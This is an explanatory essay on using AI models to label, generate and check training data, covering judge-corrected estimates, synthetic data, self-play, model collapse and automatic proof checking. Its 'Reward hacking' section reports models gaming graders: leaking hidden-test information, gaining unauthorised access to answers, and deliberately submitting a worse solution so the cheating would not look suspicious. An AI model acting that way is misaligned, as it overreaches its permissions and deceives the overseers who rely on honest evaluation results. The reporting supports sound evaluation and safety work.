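Sometimes a developer doesn't need every label to be right, only an accurate average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are wrong. In that case a biased judge can still be useful. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, has the judge label everything and people label a random sample:

estimate = mean of model labels (all items) + mean of (human label − model label) (gold sample)

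Suppose judge C labels a very large pool of replies, 2% of which are wrong, and flags 4% as wrong. People then check 1,000 replies chosen at random and find 26 wrong, while the judge flags 50 of the same replies. The estimate is 4.0 + (2.6 − 5.0), or 1.6%. The human labels alone would have given 2.6%. The sample happened to contain too many wrong replies, which we can see because the judge flagged 5% of the sample but only 4% of the pool.

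In this case the correction overshot. Adding a weight, λ, to the judge's labels fixes this:

estimate = λ × mean of M (all items) + mean of (H − λM) (gold sample)

H is the human label and M is the model's. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, so the developer can choose the one with the least variance. If the model has labelled a practically unlimited number of items, the first term has no sampling error, and with n gold labels the variance is:

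[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, M) + λ² Var(M)] / n

This is lowest when λ = Cov(H, M) / Var(M). Substituting that value leaves:

Var(H) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(H) / n, so the judge reduces it by the factor 1 − ρ².

Judge C's correlation with the expert is 0.7, so the factor is 0.51, and about 510 human labels with the judge's help give an estimate as precise as 1,000 without it. The best λ for this judge is 0.5, which would have given an estimate of 2.1% in the example. With λ = 1, the variance is the same as for human labels alone, so judge C helps only if its labels get less weight. Judge B's correlation is 0.49, so a developer would still need 760 labels with its help, and judge A wouldn't reduce the number at all, even though all three judges had 98% agreement.

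*PPI++* (2023) added this weighting to prediction-powered inference so that a poor judge can't make the estimate worse than human labels alone. The developer has to estimate λ from the gold sample, so the guarantee is weaker when that sample is small. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied the method to comparisons of machine translation systems and proposed ranking automatic metrics by the share of human labels they save, which is about ρ². Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that consistently scores worse translations higher can save labels.

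Developers can get a more precise estimate from the same budget. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the judge's probabilities instead of only its top label affects how efficient the corrected estimate is. People can also label the items on which the model is least certain instead of a purely random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods of this kind, which weight each human label by the inverse of its item's chance of selection so that the difficult items don't distort the average.

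### The factor-of-two limit

Judge C's saving of just under half is close to the maximum for a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that with such a judge, no unbiased method can cut the number of gold labels by more than half, however many labels the judge produces.

The main theorem covers evaluations in which each answer is either good or bad and the judge labels it as one or the other. People label a random sample, and the method treats the judge as a black box. The crucial assumption is that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates.

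The reason is easiest to see by counting errors. If the model is wrong on a share e of items and the judge is wrong equally often, then the judge makes as many mistakes as there are errors to find. The best it can do is catch every error and make all its mistakes as false alarms, like judge C. Half of its flags are then wrong, and the squared correlation is:

ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

This is always below one half. At an error rate of 2% it is 0.49. If half the judge's mistakes are missed errors instead, as with judge B, it falls to 0.24.

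Dorner and colleagues also show why developers can't skip the correction. Suppose a judge grades several models by comparing their answers with its own, and each model is right wherever the judge is right. A better model's extra correct answers are then all on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them as errors and ranks the models in reverse order. In a less extreme test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a Llama judge with 79% accuracy put the ten best models in the wrong order. Without further assumptions, a judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time to guarantee the right order for models a couple of points apart.

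The best possible savings calculated on real data were often well below a factor of two, and exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities increased the savings, but they still stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem also applies to newer models because it depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the model it is judging.

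Judges can beat the limit when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can, in principle, cut the gold labels needed to a quarter. A judge might be that accurate if it has a reference answer, or if there is enough data to train a specialised grader. A strong model evaluating a cheap, weak one can also beat the limit. Sampling separately from different strata, such as subjects, rarely helped much in the experiments. Dorner and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to crowd workers standing in for experts. Once a model is more accurate than the crowd, crowd labels save at most half the expert labels needed to evaluate it.

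### Wrong conclusions from plausible labels

Many researchers use model labels without correction. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads them to the wrong conclusion. The title plays on p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The team collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, including the tweet tasks from the early study of ChatGPT and crowd workers, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

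Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. With GPT-4o's labels, the tests found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, the tests missed it in 32% of cases and got its direction wrong in another 4%. High accuracy did not prevent these errors. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk did not depend on how well human annotators agreed, and passing the alternative annotator test did not rule it out.

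A dishonest researcher could choose among the models and a few wordings of the prompt to produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed.

With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels pushed it above 30%. Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference brought it down to about the intended 5%, but the rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected mix. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

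This is surprising, because in theory a well-weighted correction should be at least as good as human labels alone. A few features of the study might explain it. Many of the datasets had only a few hundred or a few thousand items, which limited the number of model labels, and the correction methods had to estimate their settings from small samples. The samples were drawn from the same human labels that produced the reference conclusions, and a sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, which favours using human labels alone. Any change in statistical significance also counted as an error, even if the two estimates barely differed, and mistakes were most common near the significance threshold. The models are from the GPT-4o generation, and better ones would probably have a lower error rate. But Baumann and colleagues found diminishing returns from larger models, so the problem may not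 have gone away.

### Measuring and training need different labels

All these corrections apply to labels used for measurement. Labels used to train a model need a different standard, because the same errors do different kinds of harm in training.

If 10% of a model's replies are unsafe, a judge that flips 20% of its labels at random will label 26% of them unsafe (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). If another model's replies are unsafe 20% of the time, the judge will label 32% unsafe, so the difference between the models shrinks from 10 points to 6. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which mainly weaken an estimated relationship in statistical analysis, from systematic errors, which can give a wrong answer however much data there is. It suggests that expert labels for 5% to 10% of the items are usually enough to correct the estimates.

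The same random flips do much less harm to a reward model. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers the share that favor A to 74%. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two scores, but A still scores higher than B, and more data can make up for the extra noise. This fits the earlier finding that reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting people's choices but trained language models that were just as good.

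Systematic errors are the bigger danger in training. If a judge overrates long answers, a developer measuring quality can use a gold sample to estimate how much this inflates the average score, then subtract that amount. But subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the model being trained still learns to write long answers. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates, so its answers become less like the ones people used to check the judge. A judge that passed a test on 100 ordinary answers before training may do badly on the answers the model writes afterwards, and the developer needs fresh gold labels on those answers to check.

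## Models that write the training questions and answers

Developers now use models to write most training questions and demonstrations, as well as to choose between answers. They call any training question, answer or label that a model produced synthetic data.

Most methods follow the same loop. People write some seed examples, and a model writes many similar questions and answers them. Programs or other models remove bad items and near-duplicates, and the developer trains a model on the rest. Some of the new items can also go into the prompt as examples for the next round.

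### From 175 tasks to 52,000

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two of its own, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then made up an input for each instruction and wrote the answer. This order worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to spot grammar errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually made up sentences without any. For such tasks the researchers had it pick the label first and then write an input to match.

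A program dropped any new instruction that was too similar to an existing one, using a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The program also dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and items that gave different answers to the same input. After filtering, 52,445 of GPT-3's instructions remained, about 300 for every one that people had written.

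None of these filters could check whether an answer was right. One of the researchers checked 200 items and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the data anyway. On unfamiliar tasks, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point scale, close to the 40.8 scored by an early version of InstructGPT.

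Data with so many wrong answers could help this much because GPT-3 was so bad at following instructions to begin with. Before this training, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when an answer was complete, so even a wrong answer in the right format was a useful example. The experiment shows that a model can learn to follow instructions from its own writing, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can learn facts that way.

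### What people still write

Two years later NVIDIA used the loop for a large commercial-grade model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), models produced over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People supplied about 20,000 items, half for fine-tuning and half as preference data for a reward model. NVIDIA sells chips used to generate synthetic data, so it has an interest in making the method look good.

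To get variety, the developers had a model list topics and subtopics, then write questions about each. Models also played both user and assistant in three-turn conversations, and the same kind of role-play can produce simulated medical consultations. The developers discarded conversations that the reward model scored low. They also used the reward model to choose between answers when they had no known solution or program to decide. On a benchmark of hard chat comparisons, it picked the better answer 87% of the time, while a prompted model judge managed 54%, where chance would be 50%. Through the reward model trained on them, the 10,000 human preference items influenced the selection of hundreds of thousands of others.

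The 98% figure also seems to count a real person's question as synthetic if a model wrote the answer. Many of NVIDIA's prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots, and others came from collections of mathematics problems. The real requests appeared harder than the synthetic ones, since the same model's answers to them scored lower for helpfulness.

The training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, also includes many questions from real people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces part of its recipe, which has about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and only 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train chatbots.

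*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and drops the separate post-training stage. The company Pleias and several universities trained a family of small open models entirely on synthetic text. The human-written sources for that text were 58,698 Wikipedia articles, 3,727 Wikibooks pages (mostly recipes) and 130 other documents. The developers used examples from a frontier model to fine-tune two generators, one to write questions about a passage and one to write answers with reasoning. Reusing each passage about 100 times produced almost 80 billion tokens.

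Prompting one large model with varied instructions had produced questions that were too similar, so the developers randomly chose each item's question type, difficulty, kind of user, language and other features. They made a refusal, correction or hedge the right response for a fifth of the items, because a model trained only on answerable questions learns to answer everything.

Their 600-million-weight model was trained on a small fraction as much text as the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B. It scored 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as expected given its sources. Nobody annotated the data in the usual sense, but Wikipedia's volunteers supplied the facts, and annotators very probably helped train the frontier model.

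In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated that an example for training a helpful chatbot costs about one cent if synthetic and $1.30 if human. Synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more did little or even made the model worse. Human data did almost nothing at that price, since $1,000 bought only 769 examples. With the 10,000 human examples that $13,000 bought, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data.

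The result on summaries is partly unfair to human labels, because Banerjee and colleagues also used the preferred answers as demonstrations, and the human-labelled summaries were collected in 2020, when models wrote worse summaries. The early plateau is more informative. A single small model wrote all the synthetic answers, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the trained model learned less from each extra example.

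### Setting problems at the edge of ability

One way past that plateau is to improve the model that writes the questions along with the model that learns from them. In self-play, a model sets problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Absolute Zero* with a single model and problems based on short computer programs.

Each task has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes the largest number, so that the input [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2]. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. When the model has to find an input, any list that gives [1, 2] counts as correct.

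When the model proposes a program and an input, the programming language Python runs the program on that input and records the output as the correct answer. Because the model doesn't have to supply the answer, it can set itself a question that it can't solve. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

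reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Tasks it always or never solves earn nothing, because the solver learns little or nothing from them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly has the solver attempt each problem eight times, and keeps the problems it gets right sometimes but not every time.

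Zhao and colleagues gave the model one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training only on code, a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its combined score for code and mathematics was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Larger models gained more (5.7 points with 3 billion weights and 13.2 with 14 billion), but a Llama model with 8 billion gained only 3.2. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human-written code and mathematics.

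Self-play is less stable without an external checker such as Python. R-Zero, a related system, relies instead on how consistently the solver answers, and *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default outcome when developers don't control which data enters training or tie the reward to something real.

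Even a perfect checker doesn't guarantee useful problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In long runs, the model that wrote the problems learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% ended up with conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems. Solving these theorems didn't help with anything else.

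To fix this, they collected 3,323 theorems as targets. For each one the solver hadn't yet proved, the problem-writer produced an easier, related theorem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was. The problem-writer's reward was the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score, so a hard problem earned little if it was irrelevant or unclear. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights could in four attempts at each.

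People still supplied the theorems, which came mostly from a collection of existing mathematics problems. When Bailey and colleagues removed them from the problem-writer's prompt, along with the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also read generated problems during a long test run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to address the faults they found.

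*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of whether training on a problem would move the solver towards a chosen goal. The method beat Absolute Zero on code and mathematics. In Lean, however, the problem-writer could learn to copy the examples in its prompt, and the developers had to reward novelty to reduce this.

### Can a model teach itself something new?

Amplify Partners argues that without people, models can only produce data from patterns they have already learned, and "cannot introduce fundamentally new skills or knowledge". The firm accepts that self-play can work in code and mathematics, but says that law, medicine and physics need people because no program can verify the work. It has a financial interest in this view, and its article ends by inviting start-ups that build annotation tools to get in touch. Whether the argument is right depends on where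 the information in the new data comes from.

The questions and answers may come from a stronger model, and training a weaker model to copy them gives it new skills, even in law. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), another NVIDIA publication, reports that the Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000 and raised its model's accuracy on questions from 15.3% to 79.3%. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a test in which adding synthetic legal text to pretraining raised a smaller model's score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. The knowledge in such data has to come from the original examples or from the model that wrote the rest. Copying therefore spreads skills that already exist, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy.

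A model can also write training data by recombining what it has already learned, with no outside check, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct*. An early version of Nemotron-4 was trained on the output of Mixtral, a weaker model, and surpassed it. NVIDIA concluded that a teacher model doesn't limit how good its student can become. But this student started from a stronger pretrained model, so Mixtral's answers probably brought out abilities the student already had.

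Recombining can be very useful. A model that knows Portuguese and contract law can write itself exercises in explaining contract law in Portuguese. But it can't use such exercises to learn about a court ruling that isn't in its training text, or to discover that something it consistently believes is false. Amplify's claim still holds in this case.

The objection that a model can only recombine its training text fails when the model searches for answers and something outside it can reject the wrong ones. When Lean accepts a proof, the model learns which of its guesses was right, and that information wasn't in its training text. To test whether the model could have found the same proofs by luck with enough attempts, Bailey and colleagues sampled from it repeatedly without training it, and self-play solved more theorems. Self-play also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement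 learning never solved. That second comparison somewhat favours self-play, because it had twice as many attempts and a second run of the ordinary method might have solved a few of those theorems too. Even so, it is hard to explain the whole result as recombination.

Amplify accounts for most of this by making an exception for code and mathematics, but whether an easy outside check exists is a more reliable guide than its list of subjects. Many physics problems have numerical answers that a program can check, while a legal memo needs a lawyer, or a model trained on lawyers' judgments, to assess it.

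### Losing the rare cases

Training on model output can also make models lose knowledge, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. Their output became more typical overall, but also included strange errors that the first model would never have produced.

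Rare cases disappear first, and random sampling alone can cause this. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each generation of the model learns perfectly from 1,000 questions sampled from the previous one. The first sample has a 0.999^1000 chance, or about 37%, of containing no question about the disease. Once the disease is missing, it can't return, because no later model has seen it. The chance that it has disappeared by the tenth generation is about 84%. Shumailov and colleagues proved that under these conditions the data eventually shrinks to a single repeated item.

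In their main experiment, they threw away the original data after the first generation. When they kept a random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping everything. They pretrained small language models on children's stories and had each one write a new set. Later models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first or better when the researchers added the new stories to the old.

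They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten units. If data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total at generation i, and the added error shrinks with the square of that share:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

The total never exceeds 1.64 units, however many generations follow. More data alone doesn't guarantee a limit. If the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

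Keeping the original data doesn't prevent all damage. With models that generate faces, it slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in synthetic data generally still does harm unless its share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they asked whether errors grow without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed dataset with an equally large real one.

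*Position* (2025) adds that some proofs show that a fixed share of real data is enough to avoid collapse, but not that it is necessary. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), errors can stay under control even as the real share approaches zero, if certain standard statistical assumptions hold. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

This theory concerns models that train on whatever earlier models produce. In practice, developers usually filter the output and keep drawing on human-written seeds, as Wang and colleagues did for six of every eight examples. The remaining risk is mostly poor coverage, since a filter can remove a bad question about a rare disease but can't detect that the data has no questions about it.

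### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can also miss harmful items that don't look harmful. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A student model fine-tuned on the lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though no reader could have found the preference in the data.

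Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training with a teacher that had a preference for wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without the system prompt used in training, the same student mentioned them in 13%.

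These results make accidental transmission less worrying for developers who fine-tune every weight. But Nief and colleagues studied animal preferences in small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in larger models that OpenAI had fine-tuned, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI had done it. Screening also has gaps beyond number lists. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety checks and still make a model misaligned.

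## Programs and environments that check answers automatically

Developers use checkers such as Python and Lean in self-play and in ordinary reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

Suppose the task is to find two prime numbers that add up to 100. There are six correct answers, from 3 + 97 to 47 + 53. A short program can identify all six by testing whether both numbers are prime and add up to 100, so the annotator who writes it doesn't need to know any of the answers. Replacing 100 with each even number from 4 to 10,000 gives 4,999 tasks. If the model attempts each one eight times, the program grades almost 40,000 answers. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 670 hours, and would have a new set to grade each time the model repeated the tasks.

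A popular training algorithm called GRPO compares the attempts at each task by giving every attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero.

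Hard tasks therefore need many attempts. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. This is consistent with the buyers' minimum of one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At the easy end of the range, one person told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

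The 4,999 prime number tasks would still teach the model little except how to find primes. To teach a different skill, someone has to come up with a different kind of task and a reliable way to check it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics is the strongest case for automatic checking, because a program can check a whole argument as well as its final answer. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If the kernel works properly, any proof it accepts is correct, regardless of its length or author.

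This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the risk of such a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage.

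A false statement like this has no proof, so the model's attempts to prove it during training are wasted. A statement that is easier than its author intended is worse, because the model gets the full reward for proving something trivial.

Mismatches can also go unnoticed in published work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 cases. One paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the proofs had passed Lean might assume it did.

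Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. The forum user skybrian quotes the account by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days before the fix, someone had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that depended on the bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, outside the kernel, and recommends checking which axioms a proof uses.

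Lean users can guard against some of these problems with Comparator, which checks that a proof proves a fixed statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run a second, independent kernel. These precautions matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model makes a huge number of attempts and earns a reward for any that gets past the checker.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

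In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents were translating the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, a task people had expected to take years. Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do it. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

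According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A mistake in an intermediate statement could waste time but couldn't make the final result wrong, because every step still had to pass Lean's checks. Only the final statement needed a separate check, and Comparator confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully.

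In October, the company Axiom Math finished a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. The most substantial one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a flaw in a published argument for it and used a different argument, as they describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

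The final statement is much harder to check than Fermat's because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code had proved it.

If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and Lean should reject any proof of it. But if a definition was too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and could still have a valid proof. An expert in group theory would need to read the definitions to rule that out, but not the millions of lines of proof.

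### Training a model to mark proofs

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check such proofs directly. They started with experts' scores and, by the end, replaced them with automatic labels.

They collected 17,503 competition problems from a website and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. Shao and colleagues used the scores to train a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score. Its reward was:

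1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while making up the faults. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

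The verifier then served as the reward model for a third model, the generator, which wrote a proof and graded it. The proof counted for 0.76 of the reward and the grading for 0.24. The generator received nothing if it rated a worthless proof as perfect, but 0.24 if it rated the proof as worthless and described the faults accurately. A perfect proof with accurate grading received 1, so the generator could increase its reward by finding and fixing errors before finishing.

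As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier suggest possible errors for people to review. They noticed that judging a suggested error is easier than finding one, so they automated the review as well.

In the automated process, the verifier checked each proof many times. When a check reported a fault, the meta-verifier assessed that report several times, and a majority vote decided whether to uphold it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If the checks found no valid fault, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

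Repeated checks help most when the verifier's errors are random. If it has a 30% chance of detecting a fault on each check, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses the fault in all eight checks is less than 6%. But if it can't detect a certain kind of fault, more checks won't help. The flawed proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to treat such proofs as correct.

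Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate. The final model's results are better evidence. Experts who marked its best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The automatic labels were clearly good enough to help train a strong model, but these results don't show how many were wrong.

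### Inside a training environment

In a training environment, a model may have to click, search or edit files before the grader has a result to check. In a copy of Excel, for example, the model might turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare that table with a reference answer. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a software project often supports only one.

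An environment can also produce demonstrations automatically. The developer keeps the attempts that passed and uses them for supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain heard that this is especially common at companies behind the leaders, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments, and older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing now sell them too. AI companies also build their own to avoid vendors' margins, keep their plans secret and use their staff's expertise. Some work with the makers of the software. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A website copy costs around $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Buyers pay roughly four to five times as much for exclusive use.

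Training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing, according to an estimate by Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite, so a faulty task can waste more than it cost to make. The interviewees found maintaining quality harder than finding experts. Managers have to keep contractors motivated, check their work, and make sure they don't just have a model do it.

Models already write much of the software for environments, with mixed results. One researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people have a model write it without much checking. DeepSeek automated more of the process for its V3.2 model in 2025. An agent gathered data for a subject such as travel planning, wrote tools for using it, and then created a task, a solution and a program to check answers. It gradually made the task harder and added tools when necessary. This removes most of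 the manual work, but the agent's misunderstandings can end up in both the task and its checker.

### Reward hacking

A checker with a bug makes the same mistake every time. For example, a simple way to test for primes is to look for a divisor between 2 and one less than the number. For negative numbers that range is empty, so a careless program finds no divisors and counts them all as prime. A model could then get a perfect score on all 4,999 tasks by memorising one prime, 10,007, and subtracting it from each target number. For 100, it would answer 10,007 and −9,907.

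A person would probably notice the first negative number, but the program would reward all 40,000 answers. One line of code requiring both numbers to be at least 2 would fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. People look for ways to cheat, read suspicious attempts and fix the grader, then run the model again to see whether it finds another way to cheat.

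*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes several more elaborate real cases. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so flagging only perfect scores would not catch this kind of cheating.

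### Auditing the tests

Faulty tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a real fix to a public software project, and the model passes if its own fix passes the project's tests. To build the set, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection, three people per task, and remove the faulty ones.

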